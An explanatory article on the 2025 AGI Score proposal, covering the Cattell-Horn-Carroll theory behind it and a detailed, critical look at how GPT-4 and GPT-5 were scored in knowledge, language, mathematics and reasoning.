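# Scoring AI models as a percentage of AGI with tests of human abilities

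## The October 2025 proposal and the theory of human abilities behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with something like the full breadth of human intellect, rather than one that does a single thing well, such as playing chess or recognising faces. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (October 2025) proposed the AGI Score, which attempts to express as a percentage how much of that breadth an AI model has. They turned a standard theory of human mental abilities into ten domains worth ten percentage points each, and graded two OpenAI models. GPT-4, from 2023, received 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, received 57%. Under their definition, a system that reaches 100% counts as AGI.

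### A term without a fixed meaning

People have talked about machines with general intelligence for decades without agreeing on how to recognise one. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. To pass the later "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine would have to walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* gives both examples and describes how unsettled the term remains while claims of AGI grow more common. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, some people define AGI by benchmark results, and others by a system's internal workings, its economic impact or a feeling about it.

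Hendrycks and colleagues also complain that the criteria for AGI shift each time AI systems master tasks that people once thought only a human mind could do, from mathematics to art. They call the term a "constantly moving goalpost". Two people can then argue for years about how near AGI is while meaning different things by it, and no new result from a laboratory would settle the argument.

The October 2025 proposal defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. A system needs both, so a chess program doesn't qualify because it lacks breadth. Since people can disagree about what a well-educated adult can do, the proposal relies mainly on a list of abilities and tests for each one.

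The paper's 33 authors are an unusually mixed group. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. His co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and Gary Marcus of New York University, who has spent years criticising deep learning's limits. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the physicist Max Tegmark and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt are also co-authors. The most important co-author for the method is Kevin McGrew of the Institute for Applied Psychometrics. He is one of the main developers of the theory of human intelligence on which the whole score is based, though he is not an AI researcher.

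### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Hendrycks and colleagues draw on psychology because humans are the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study. Psychologists have given people batteries of mental tests for more than a century and have a well-developed account of the abilities those tests measure. The dominant version is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

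The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical technique. Suppose a psychologist gives several hundred people a dozen different tests and calculates how closely the results of each pair of tests are correlated. People with large vocabularies also tend to know many facts, and people who are good at mentally rotating shapes tend to be good at other spatial puzzles. Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce these correlations. Each test has a "loading" on each factor, a number that measures how strongly the test's results follow that factor.

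With only one factor, the expected correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. If they correlate at 0.75 instead, they must have something else in common, and the analyst adds another factor to account for it. The analyst chooses a name for each factor, such as "fluid reasoning", by looking at which tests load on it, because the mathematics doesn't supply one.

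*Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) works through an example that McGrew and Carroll began in May 2003, weeks before Carroll's death, and that McGrew finished in 2022. They analyzed the results of 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 on 46 tests. The final model had one large general factor and ten broad factors below it. Thirty-five of the tests had loadings of at least 0.50 on the general factor. Over and above the general factor, a picture-vocabulary test loaded at 0.65 on a factor for acquired knowledge, and a test of discovering the rule behind a set of examples loaded at 0.54 on a factor for fluid reasoning.

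Carroll had done this on a far larger scale. For a book in 1993 he reanalysed more than 460 datasets from earlier studies and arranged the results in three levels, which he called strata:

- Narrow abilities, at the bottom, are specific skills such as induction (finding the rule behind examples) or spatial scanning (finding a path through a maze).
- Broad abilities, in the middle, group related narrow ones. Fluid reasoning, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, covers induction and deduction. Visual processing covers spatial scanning and the mental rotation of objects.
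- General intelligence, or *g*, sits at the top and stands for whatever all the tests have in common.

Cattell and Horn's own research had produced a list of broad abilities similar to Carroll's, but the three never formally merged their theories. In 1999 the test author Richard Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a common label, largely for convenience, and McGrew compares the result to an arranged marriage. Horn rejected *g* as a statistical abstraction, while Carroll defended it. McGrew now recommends the plural "CHC theories".

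The number of abilities also varies. *Age and Sex Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Cognitive Abilities* lists more than 70 narrow abilities and about ten broad ones, while *Factor Structure of the KABC-II at Ages 5 and 6*, which uses a later revision of the theory, lists more than 90 narrow abilities and 18 broad ones. Anyone who builds a score on CHC therefore has to choose which broad abilities to include and where to draw the lines between them.

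The theory has shaped the tests that psychologists use. McGrew describes it as the cornerstone of most major intelligence tests given to one person at a time. Test designers can use it to decide which broad abilities to cover. They then write separate tasks for each ability and use factor analysis to check whether the results cluster as planned. According to *Accounting for Intraindividual Profiles in the Wechsler Intelligence Scales*, the Wechsler test for children, the most frequently used intelligence test, now mostly follows CHC. Riverside Insights (2025), which publishes another leading battery, the Woodcock-Johnson V, reports that the developers of the 2025 edition compared the structure of the test results with the CHC model in six age groups.

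McGrew is also the first author of that battery. With him as a co-author of the AGI paper, the adaptation had expert supervision, but it also means that one of the people calling CHC the "most empirically validated model" of human intelligence helped to build it. Psychologists still dispute parts of the model, but the claim is not eccentric, since the test industry has largely organised itself around CHC.

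### From the theory to ten domains

Psychologists designed their test batteries to isolate abilities from one another, so Hendrycks and colleagues check an AI system for each narrow ability in turn. They object to giving the system hard, realistic tasks and counting the successes, because a system can often pass such a task by using something it does well to compensate for something it cannot do. For example, a model that retains nothing from one day to the next may still appear to know a project well if someone pastes all the project's documents into every conversation.

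The ten domains, with the abbreviations that the paper uses, are as follows.

- General knowledge (K): familiar facts about the world, covering common sense, science, social science, history and culture.
- Reading and writing ability (RW): everything from recognising letters to understanding long documents, composing clear text and correcting English usage.
- Mathematical ability (M): arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.
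- On-the-spot reasoning (R): solving new problems that learned routines do not cover, through deduction, induction, planning, working out what other people believe, and adapting to rules that nobody has stated.
- Working memory (WM): holding information in attention and manipulating it there, whether it arrives as text, sound, images or a mixture.
- Long-term memory storage (MS): learning something new and keeping it, such as a person's name, the plot of a film or yesterday's shopping list.
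- Long-term memory retrieval (MR): calling up stored knowledge fluently and accurately, without making things up (in AI jargon, without hallucinating).
- Visual processing (V): interpreting, reasoning about and producing images and short videos, and searching a complicated picture.
- Auditory processing (A): distinguishing speech sounds, transcribing speech, speaking naturally, keeping a rhythm and judging music.
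- Speed (S): doing simple things quickly, including reading, writing, arithmetic and reacting to a signal.

The AGI Score's domains follow CHC's broad abilities closely, though not exactly. Many CHC lists treat long-term storage and retrieval as a single broad ability, but McGrew includes separating them among recent proposals for revising the theory. The AGI Score does separate them, so storage alone is worth ten points. But it combines perceptual speed, reaction time and the handling of a mouse pointer into one speed domain, whereas CHC researchers distinguish several kinds of speed.

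Hendrycks and colleagues split social skill across three domains rather than giving it its own. They put empathy, in the sense of understanding others, under common sense in general knowledge, reading emotion in a face under visual processing, and theory of mind (attributing beliefs to other people) under on-the-spot reasoning. They concede that the domains depend on one another. Following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and answering a question about what someone believes takes general knowledge as well as reasoning.

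Each domain is worth ten points to reward breadth. The authors acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. The two models' totals follow.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge (K) | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing ability (RW) | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematical ability (M) | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning (R) | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory (WM) | 2% | 4% |
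| Long-term memory storage (MS) | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval (MR) | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing (V) | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing (A) | 0% | 6% |
| Speed (S) | 3% | 3% |
| AGI Score | 27% | 57% |

The first version of the paper had GPT-5 at 58%, the figure that appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*.

GPT-5 scores 29 of the 30 points available for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 28 of the 70 available in the other seven domains. Hendrycks and colleagues call such an uneven set of scores a "jagged" cognitive profile, and they recommend publishing the profile alongside the total. GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 is just as uneven. Reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing account for 17 of those points. Another ten, a third of the measured progress between 2023 and 2025, come from vision and hearing. GPT-4 scored zero in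 both because the version they graded could not process images or sound, or speak. Scores did not change in speed, memory retrieval or memory storage, and both models scored zero in memory storage.

### What the authors claim to measure

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the score as a large collection of task specifications with examples, which anyone can use to examine a system by hand. It is not a dataset or an automatic test. They name existing datasets for some tasks, but they usually treat success on a dataset as necessary for a point, not sufficient. Graders can bring in better tests as these appear, so the definition need not become outdated when a benchmark leaks into training data or becomes too easy. However, graders have to use judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could give the same model different scores.

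The proposal compares AI systems with one person, not with the combined expertise of all educated people, which would already be superhuman. A score of 100% stands for somebody "highly proficient" who has mastered every tested dimension, which the proposal distinguishes from merely having a college degree. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus or cannot hold a beat, so a reader who takes "well-educated adult" to mean a typical graduate will underestimate what 100% requires.

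The proposal's scope is deliberately limited. It tests mental abilities but not physical ones, so motor skills and the sense of touch don't count toward the score, and a system could in principle reach 100% without being able to pick up a cup. Moving a mouse pointer, which is part of the speed domain, comes closest to an exception. The examples are in English, and the authors acknowledge that they carry cultural assumptions. The knowledge questions cover only some subjects.

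The score also measures human-level ability, not economic effect. Hendrycks and colleagues state that it does not directly predict automation or how fast AI will spread through the economy. By contrast, OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

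To keep AGI apart from other things that people fear or hope for, the paper gives separate names to several kinds of advanced AI. Three of them are easy to confuse with AGI:

- Replacement AI performs almost all tasks, physical ones included, more effectively and more cheaply than people, so that human labour becomes economically obsolete.
- Recursive AI can carry out the entire cycle of AI research and development on its own and produce markedly more advanced systems without human input.
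- Superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest.

The authors do not put these in a fixed order, and they expect that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. For example, a system that cannot follow a melody would score below 100%, but it could still qualify as Recursive AI if it could do all the work of an AI laboratory.

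## How one domain is scored, from questions to points

General knowledge is the easiest domain to follow because it relies mostly on school exams. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as knowledge that most well-educated people have, or that is important enough that most of them have come across it. GPT-4 scored 8 of the domain's 10 points, and GPT-5 scored 9.

In CHC terms, the domain merges two broad abilities. Comprehension-knowledge is, roughly, what people absorb from their language and culture, while domain-specific knowledge is what they know about particular subjects. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which compares the ten domains with McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities, lists the two separately. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the domain into five parts, which reflect the school curriculum about as much as CHC. They match four of the parts to narrow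 abilities: "general verbal information" for both commonsense and culture, "general science information" for science, and "geography achievement" for social science. They name no narrow ability for history.

| Part (2 points each) | How a model earns the points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Commonsense | Both points or none | 2 | 2 |
| Science | One point per subject, up to two: physics, chemistry, biology | 2 | 2 |
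| Social science | One point per subject, up to two: psychology, microeconomics, macroeconomics, geography, comparative government | 2 | 2 |
| History | One point per subject, up to two: European, US, world and art history | 2 | 2 |
| Culture | One point for current affairs, one for popular culture | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 8 | 9 |

### Commonsense

Commonsense here means background knowledge so obvious that people rarely state it. The example questions, which are of four kinds, ask what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, what a passenger does between arriving at an airport and boarding, whether a sandwich takes longer to make than a loaf of bread, and whether people would be angry at someone who burned children for fun. The model reads and answers the questions in text, without a search engine or other outside tools.

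Hendrycks and colleagues add two existing datasets with pass marks. Each PIQA question gives a practical goal and two ways of reaching it, only one of which makes physical sense. To pass, a model must get more than 85% right, while guessing would get about 50%. Each question in the Commonsense Morality section of ETHICS, a dataset Hendrycks helped create, describes what somebody did and asks whether it was clearly wrong. The model must get more than 80% of these right.

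A model that misses the mark on either PIQA or ETHICS gets nothing for commonsense, because this part has no partial credit. Clearing both marks doesn't guarantee the two points, because PIQA covers physical sense and ETHICS covers moral sense, but neither is aimed at social routines, such as boarding an aeroplane, or at how long things take. A grader has to question the model on these by hand and decide whether the answers are good enough. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both models the full two points but don't report the models' accuracies on the two tests.

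### Advanced Placement exams and the two-subject cap

Science, social science and history are scored in the same way and together make up six of the ten points. The main evidence is a model's results on US Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which secondary-school students take after a course at roughly first-year university level. The exams are marked from 1 to 5, and a 5 in a subject earns one point. For physics, a model needs a 5 on both AP Physics 1 and AP Physics 2 to earn the one point.

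The science questions don't require calculus. One physics example asks for the net force on a 2 kg object moving at a constant 3 m/s. The answer is zero whatever the mass and speed, because an object needs a net force only to change its velocity. The chemistry examples, such as finding the pH of a sodium acetate solution, are harder for anyone who has forgotten the course.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that a 5 on an AP exam often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of test-takers or better. These test-takers are a demanding comparison group because they have usually just spent a year on the subject. But a model doesn't need many 5s. Within each part, proficiency in one subject earns one point, and proficiency in two or more earns two, the maximum.

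A model that is proficient in chemistry and biology but hopeless at physics gets two points for science, the same as a model that is expert in all three. Proficiency in microeconomics and macroeconomics is enough for both social science points, even if the model can't answer any psychology or geography questions. The three parts cover twelve subjects, and a model can earn all six points with six of them, as long as two are in each part. Six subjects with a worse spread earn less. For example, all five social sciences plus biology would earn three points: two for social science, one for science and none for history.

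The stated purpose of the cap is to require "appreciable knowledge" of science rather than knowledge of every subject. This fits a definition based on one educated person, who may well know a lot of chemistry and very little physics. It also stops a model from accumulating points by memorising every textbook, which language models are good at.

Because of the cap, a model's score in the domain can't rise much once it is past the threshold. GPT-4 already had full marks in four of the five parts, so GPT-5 could gain at most two points, all of them in culture, however much more science or history it had learned. Combining a cap with a high pass mark also conflicts a little with the aim of rewarding breadth. On the exams alone, a model with a 4 in all twelve subjects would get zero points, while a model with a 5 in six well-chosen subjects and a 1 in the rest would get all six.

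### Checking GPT-4's six exam points

Readers can check some of this against OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives marks on simulated AP exams for versions of GPT-4 with and without image input. Hendrycks and colleagues graded a GPT-4 without image input, so the text-only marks are the closest match.

| Part | Text-only GPT-4's AP marks | Points from those marks | Points awarded |
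|---|---|---:|---:|
| Science | Biology 5, Chemistry 4, Physics 2 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Social science | Psychology 5, Macroeconomics 5, Microeconomics 4 | 2 | 2 |
| History | Art History 5, US History 4, World History 4 | 1 | 2 |

The exams account for four of the six points that GPT-4 received. The other two may still be right, because a grader can award a point on evidence other than a 5, and later versions of GPT-4 may have done better than the one OpenAI tested in early 2023. The history point, for example, could rest on European History, for which OpenAI reported no result, or on US History, where the version with image input got a 5.

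The second science point is harder to explain. Image input made no difference to the three science marks. AP Physics 1 is missing from OpenAI's results, but a 5 on it would not have earned the physics point, which also requires a 5 on Physics 2. Presumably Hendrycks and colleagues either tested the model themselves or decided that a 4 in chemistry, plus good answers elsewhere, was close enough. They don't say which, so a reader can't work out how the point was awarded.

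Deciding whether a language model has earned a "5" takes some judgement. OpenAI used past papers and bought practice exams, and it hired one or two qualified contractors to mark each set of essays, including those in the three history exams. It then converted the results into AP marks with calculators from a public study site. Where a written question included a picture, OpenAI's staff described the picture in words. Hendrycks and colleagues specify that the history part tests images as well as text, but they gave full marks to a version of GPT-4 that couldn't process images, which a stricter grader could reasonably have refused to do.

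### Culture, where the two models differ

The culture part gives one point for current affairs and one for popular culture. It has no exam or stated pass mark. For each point, the paper gives only a few example questions, which it describes as US-centric.

The current affairs questions include who the president of the United States is, whether Microsoft's market value exceeds five trillion dollars, and whether Russia and Ukraine are at war. The model may use a search engine for these questions, although the paper usually restricts outside tools. This exception makes sense because the answers can change after a model's training ends, but it means the point is partly for looking things up.

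The popular culture questions use pictures and sound as well as text. In one of them the tester shows a picture and asks who it is. In another the tester plays the first 18 seconds of "White Christmas", stops after "I'm dreaming of a White", and asks for the next word. A third plays "Magmoor Caverns", a piece of video game music, and asks whether most people in the country would have heard it. (They wouldn't.)

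GPT-4's zero is therefore weak evidence that it knew little about culture. It could almost certainly have completed the line from "White Christmas" if someone had typed it, but it couldn't hear the song. GPT-5 received one of the two points, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't say which. I think the point was more likely for current affairs than for popular culture, since GPT-5 can search the web and scored zero for musical judgement in the auditory domain.

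The one-point gap between the models in this domain probably reflects what they could see, hear and look up more than what they had learned.

### The kinds of rule in the paper

The other nine domains use the same few kinds of rule as general knowledge, plus direct comparisons with human performance.

| Rule | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary test | Failing loses the point, but passing doesn't secure it | PIQA above 85% |
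| Sufficient test | Passing earns the point, but failing leaves it open | A 5 on AP Biology; over 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems |
| All or nothing | No credit for partial success | Commonsense; visual reasoning, where a model must be proficient at every task |
| Cap | Further successes earn nothing | Two subjects in science |
| Human comparison | Points depend on how people perform | Speed tests, where a model must match the average well-educated adult |
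| Examples only | The grader decides what counts as success | Culture; keeping a musical rhythm |

Graders can use their judgement to withhold a point from a model that passed a necessary test, or to award one to a model that failed a sufficient test, as may have happened with GPT-4 and chemistry. The wording doesn't always make clear which kind a test is. For reading long documents, a score above 55% on the LongBench v2 benchmark "suggests proficiency", which could describe either kind.

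Most of the sufficient tests come with the condition "subject to memorization and robustness checks". Without it, a model could earn a point by reciting answers from its training data. For example, text-only GPT-4 got a 5 on the full World History exam, but OpenAI found 47% of the questions in the training data. The score fell to a 4 when OpenAI excluded those questions, and OpenAI reported the lower score.

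Hendrycks and colleagues suggest checking robustness by rewording the questions or asking similar ones to see whether the model still succeeds. They don't say how far its results can fall before it loses the point.

### Solving a dataset and solving a task

These rules depend on a distinction between a dataset and a task. A dataset is a fixed list of questions with answers, such as PIQA, and a task is the ability those questions are meant to sample, such as knowing how the everyday world works. Hendrycks and colleagues award points for tasks, and warn that a model can answer all their examples without having solved the task, because the examples don't cover all of it.

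Defining the test by tasks rather than fixed datasets makes it possible to replace a benchmark that has leaked or become too easy. It also helps because automatic tests usually cover only part of the ability they are named after, and fixed answers can go out of date. A dataset that stored the name of the US president in 2024 would have the wrong answer a year later, but the task of knowing about recent events would be the same.

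The drawback is that the grader has much more to decide. Two people who run PIQA the same way on the same model should get nearly the same accuracy, but they may disagree about how many airport questions to ask, how many songs a model has to recognise, or whether a 4 in chemistry is close enough.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of deciding whether a system counts as AGI, makes a similar criticism. It credits the proposal with taking its domains from a theory that the proposal's proponents cannot revise, but finds that they still have discretion over how to adapt human tests to machines. The credit is a little generous, since McGrew contributed to both the theory and the proposal. The criticism seems right, at least for general knowledge, and so does the proposed remedy of disclosing the choices. Here that would mean publishing the exam marks,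 the questions that graders asked by hand and the evidence for GPT-4's second science point.

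## Scoring language, mathematics and reasoning

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, and 17 of them came from three domains: four from reading and writing, six from mathematics and seven from on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 scores 27 of the 30 points available in these domains, so a later model can add at most three, all in reasoning.

| Domain | Part | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
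| Reading and writing | Letters and words | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Reading comprehension | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| | Writing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | English usage | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Algebra | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| | Geometry | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | Probability | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| | Calculus | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | Induction | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| | Theory of mind | 2 | 0 | 2 |
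| | Planning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Adaptation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Reading and writing

The point for letters and words depends on questions a young child could answer, such as how many times "r" occurs in "raspberry" or which letter is missing from "do_r". GPT-4 did not earn the point. Before a language model receives text, software splits it into tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words, so the model can miscount the letters even in a word it uses correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's weakness to its "difficulty with token-level understanding".

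Reading comprehension has one point each for sentences, paragraphs and documents. The sentence tests are Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. For example, if a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, "it" must be the trophy. A model earns the point if it solves such puzzles reliably, and a score above 85% on WinoGrande, a large collection of them, counts as strong evidence that it does. For the paragraph point, a model must pass three thresholds: 85% on CoQA (a series of questions about a passage), 90% on ReCoRD (reading that relies on commonsense) and 80% on LAMBADA (predicting a word from the wider passage).

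For documents, a model should score 55% on LongBench v2, a set of demanding questions about long texts. It should also invent material less than 1% of the time on a hallucination test from the company Vectara, because a good reader notices when a document doesn't contain the answer. GPT-4 earned two of the three reading points. It almost certainly missed the one for documents, since Hendrycks and colleagues mention that its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) was small.

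Writing has the most lenient scoring rule in the domain. The test is the essay task from the GRE, a US exam for entry to graduate school, which examiners mark out of 6. A mark of 4 earns all three writing points, including those for sentences and paragraphs. GPT-4 already had full marks, so better essays couldn't raise its score.

The English usage tests are mostly proofreading. At sentence level, the model judges whether sentences are acceptable English. One example, "I bought an Italian hunting blue little antique beautiful cap," has its adjectives in the wrong order. The model's judgements must correlate above 60% with those in the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or not. For paragraphs and documents, the grader plants typos and asks the model to find them. The two sample documents contain five and six typos. GPT-4 received one of the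 three usage points, and GPT-5 received all three.

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's poor proofreading to its use of tokens, small context window and imprecise working memory, the same causes they give for its other failures in the domain. So GPT-5 gained its four points for spelling, handling long documents and catching mistakes, not for writing better prose.

### Mathematics and its ceiling

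Each of the five parts of mathematics has two levels. A model gets one point for rudimentary ability and a second for proficiency.

| Part | Rudimentary (first point) | Proficient (second point) | Sufficient for both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculations with numbers of up to five digits | Basic word problems | Above 95% on GSM8K |
| Algebra | SAT | MathCounts, state and national rounds | Above 90% on the algebra in MATH |
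| Geometry | SAT | MathCounts, state and national rounds | Above 95% on the geometry in MATH |
| Probability | SAT | Undergraduate calculations | No test named |
| Calculus | AP Calculus AB | AP Calculus BC and calculus with several variables | No test named |

The SAT is a US university entrance test, and MathCounts is a competition for pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. MATH, which Hendrycks helped create, is a dataset of mathematics problems. The two-level rule is more lenient than the all-or-nothing rule for commonsense, and this helped GPT-4 in algebra and probability, where it was competent only at the easier level.

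One of the proficient algebra problems gives three whole numbers, *a*, 720 and *b*, in increasing order with a constant ratio between them. The task is to find the smallest possible *b* and add up its digits. Since *a* × *b* must equal 720², *b* must be a divisor of 720² larger than 720. The smallest is 768, which makes *a* 675, and the digits of 768 add up to 21. Many educated adults would struggle to find this solution, although it takes only a few lines.

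The undergraduate probability example is similar in difficulty. An airline accepts 12 reservations for a plane with 10 seats. Seven passengers will certainly come, and each of the other five has a 50% chance of coming. There are too few seats if at least four of those five come. This happens in six of the 32 equally likely combinations, so the probability is 6/32, or 0.1875. In the hardest type of calculus example, a student has to find the critical points of a function of two variables by setting two derivatives to zero and solving the resulting equations.

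GPT-4 scored zero in geometry, but readers can't tell how much of that was due to its lack of vision, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't publish its answers. Some of the geometry examples, at both levels, come with a diagram, which GPT-4 couldn't process. Others don't need one, such as finding the side of an equilateral triangle with the same perimeter as a square with sides of 3.

The hardest mathematics examples come from school competitions, undergraduate probability and multivariable calculus, and none of the examples requires a proof. GPT-5 already has all ten points, so the research-level mathematics that models produced in 2026 can't raise the score. This limit follows from the definition of AGI, which compares a system with one well-educated adult, not a professional mathematician. But the limit also prevents the mathematics score from distinguishing between strong models.

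### The reasoning tests

On-the-spot reasoning corresponds to fluid reasoning in CHC theory. In people, fluid reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume the same holds for AI, so they give on-the-spot reasoning no extra weight.

| Part | Test | Pass mark | Status of the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0 | 86% | Sufficient |
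| Induction | Raven's matrices, in words and in pictures | 50th and 90th percentiles | Determines the points directly |
| Theory of mind | FANToM and ToMBench | 87.5% and 85.4% | Both necessary |
| Planning | Natural Plan and PlanBench BlocksWorld | 90% on each | Both necessary |
| Adaptation | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Fewer than 15 errors | Sufficient |

In a typical deduction question, David knows Jack and is a friend of Ms. Lin. Everyone who knows Jack has a master's degree, and everyone who knows Ms. Lin is from Shanghai, so David has a master's degree and is from Shanghai. The 86% mark, labelled human-level, matches the human result in *LogiQA* (2020), which introduced the first version of the dataset. The best model in that paper scored 35%. If Hendrycks and colleagues took the human figure from the first version, it may not fit the revised questions exactly.

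By 2025, models did about as well as people on questions of this type. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports model scores of 81% to 90% on four-choice questions about arguments, compared with 85% for human test-takers. GPT-5's two points for deduction are therefore believable, although Hendrycks and colleagues don't report its accuracy on LogiQA 2.0.

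The theory-of-mind questions test whether a model can work out what somebody could know. In one example, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to recognise that Mary probably doesn't know about the mould, even though the model has been told about it. A system must reach the human level on both FANToM and ToMBench to get either of the two points.

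One planning problem is to arrange a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities, and the traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The stays add up to 16 days, so each of the two travel days must count for both the city of departure and the city of arrival. London must come second because of the flights, and Bucharest last because of the meeting. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. No human result is given for the 90% required on planning, unlike the marks for deduction and theory of mind.

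### The percentile rule for induction

Induction is worth four points, more than any other part of these three domains. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a series of three-by-three grids with the bottom-right cell missing. The test-taker works out the rules along the rows and columns and fills the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles, each in a verbal and a visual version. Keeping them private makes it less likely that the puzzles were in a model's training data, but prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement.

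The grader finds the percentile a model would occupy in a human population on each set and averages the two. The model gets no points if the average is below the 50th percentile, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two points from the 90th upwards. The grader scores the puzzles in words and the puzzles in pictures separately, for a maximum of four points.

For example, a model at the 96th percentile on one verbal set and the 80th on the other averages 88 and receives one point, as would any model averaging between the 50th and 89th percentiles. If it reached the 84th on the second set, its average would be 90 and it would receive two points.

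GPT-5 received two of the four points, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how these divide between words and pictures. The model could have been excellent in words and below average in pictures, which would suggest a problem with vision, or moderately above average in both, which would suggest a more general limit on reasoning.

The best outside evidence comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-5, on matrices in both forms. The text puzzles used strings of characters whose length might, for example, increase from three to five to seven along a row. GPT-5 solved 54% of these when it chose from eight options and 60.5% when it wrote its own answer. Nine human volunteers averaged 43% and 44%, respectively.

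If human scores follow a bell curve with the spread that Haznitrama and colleagues report, GPT-5's results would put it near the 75th and 81st percentiles, which would earn one of the two verbal points. Nine young adults are far too few to establish a percentile, and the puzzles were different, so this only roughly indicates that GPT-5 could beat the average person on verbal puzzles without reaching the 90th percentile.

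The models generally did better on the text puzzles than on the picture puzzles, whereas people find the text version harder. The human volunteers struggled with the text puzzles, but people average 81% on the picture puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues took from an existing dataset. Scoring by percentile can allow for this difference if the grader has human results for both versions. Hendrycks and colleagues don't describe the people their percentiles are based on, or say whether any of them took the verbal version.

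### GPT-5's zero for adaptation

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. The player hears whether each match was right but isn't told the rule, which changes without warning after a run of correct matches. Making fewer than 15 errors is enough to earn the adaptation point, which GPT-5 didn't get.

This is surprising because older models had already done well enough. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave a 64-card version to three models and 30 people. They ran each model ten times under each of four conditions. Adding together the two kinds of error they report gives these averages:

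| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text, reasoning step by step | 9.7 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| Pictures, reasoning step by step | 18.8 | 19.7 | 9.4 |
| Text, answering directly | 40.3 | 40.0 | 38.8 |
| Pictures, answering directly | 38.9 | 41.7 | 27.6 |

The human participants averaged 9.7 errors. All three models would have met the mark in text if they reasoned first, but would have failed badly if they answered at once. Memory of a famous test doesn't seem to explain the good results, because the models did about as well when Hao and colleagues disguised the test as a classification of alien planets.

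Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which doesn't always use the slower "thinking" mode. They don't say whether they gave it pictures or text. Either the mode or the input format could have lost it the point. Haznitrama and colleagues found that card sorting was the strongest of their three tests for the models as a group, which is another reason to doubt that GPT-5 lacked the ability altogether. The length of the test also matters, because the mark is a number of errors, not a percentage.

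### What GPT-4's zero means

Most of the points for on-the-spot reasoning give no partial credit, so GPT-4's score of zero doesn't show that its ability is "negligible", as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it. Induction has an intermediate level, but a model must reach the 50th percentile of people to earn even one point. A model that improves from 40% to 85% on LogiQA 2.0, a test of deduction, gains no points from the test, while one more percentage point gains it two. A grader could still award those two points on other evidence, but deduction has no rudimentary level like the one in mathematics.

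GPT-4 had partial success on reasoning tests. *GLoRE* (2023), a collection of logical reasoning tests, includes results for GPT-4 ranging from 66% to 76%, compared with 52% to 60% for ChatGPT. Hao and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4 matched or beat people on most theory-of-mind tests. Those tests may not have included the two that count here, and a model that does well on one of the two but narrowly fails the other gets zero.

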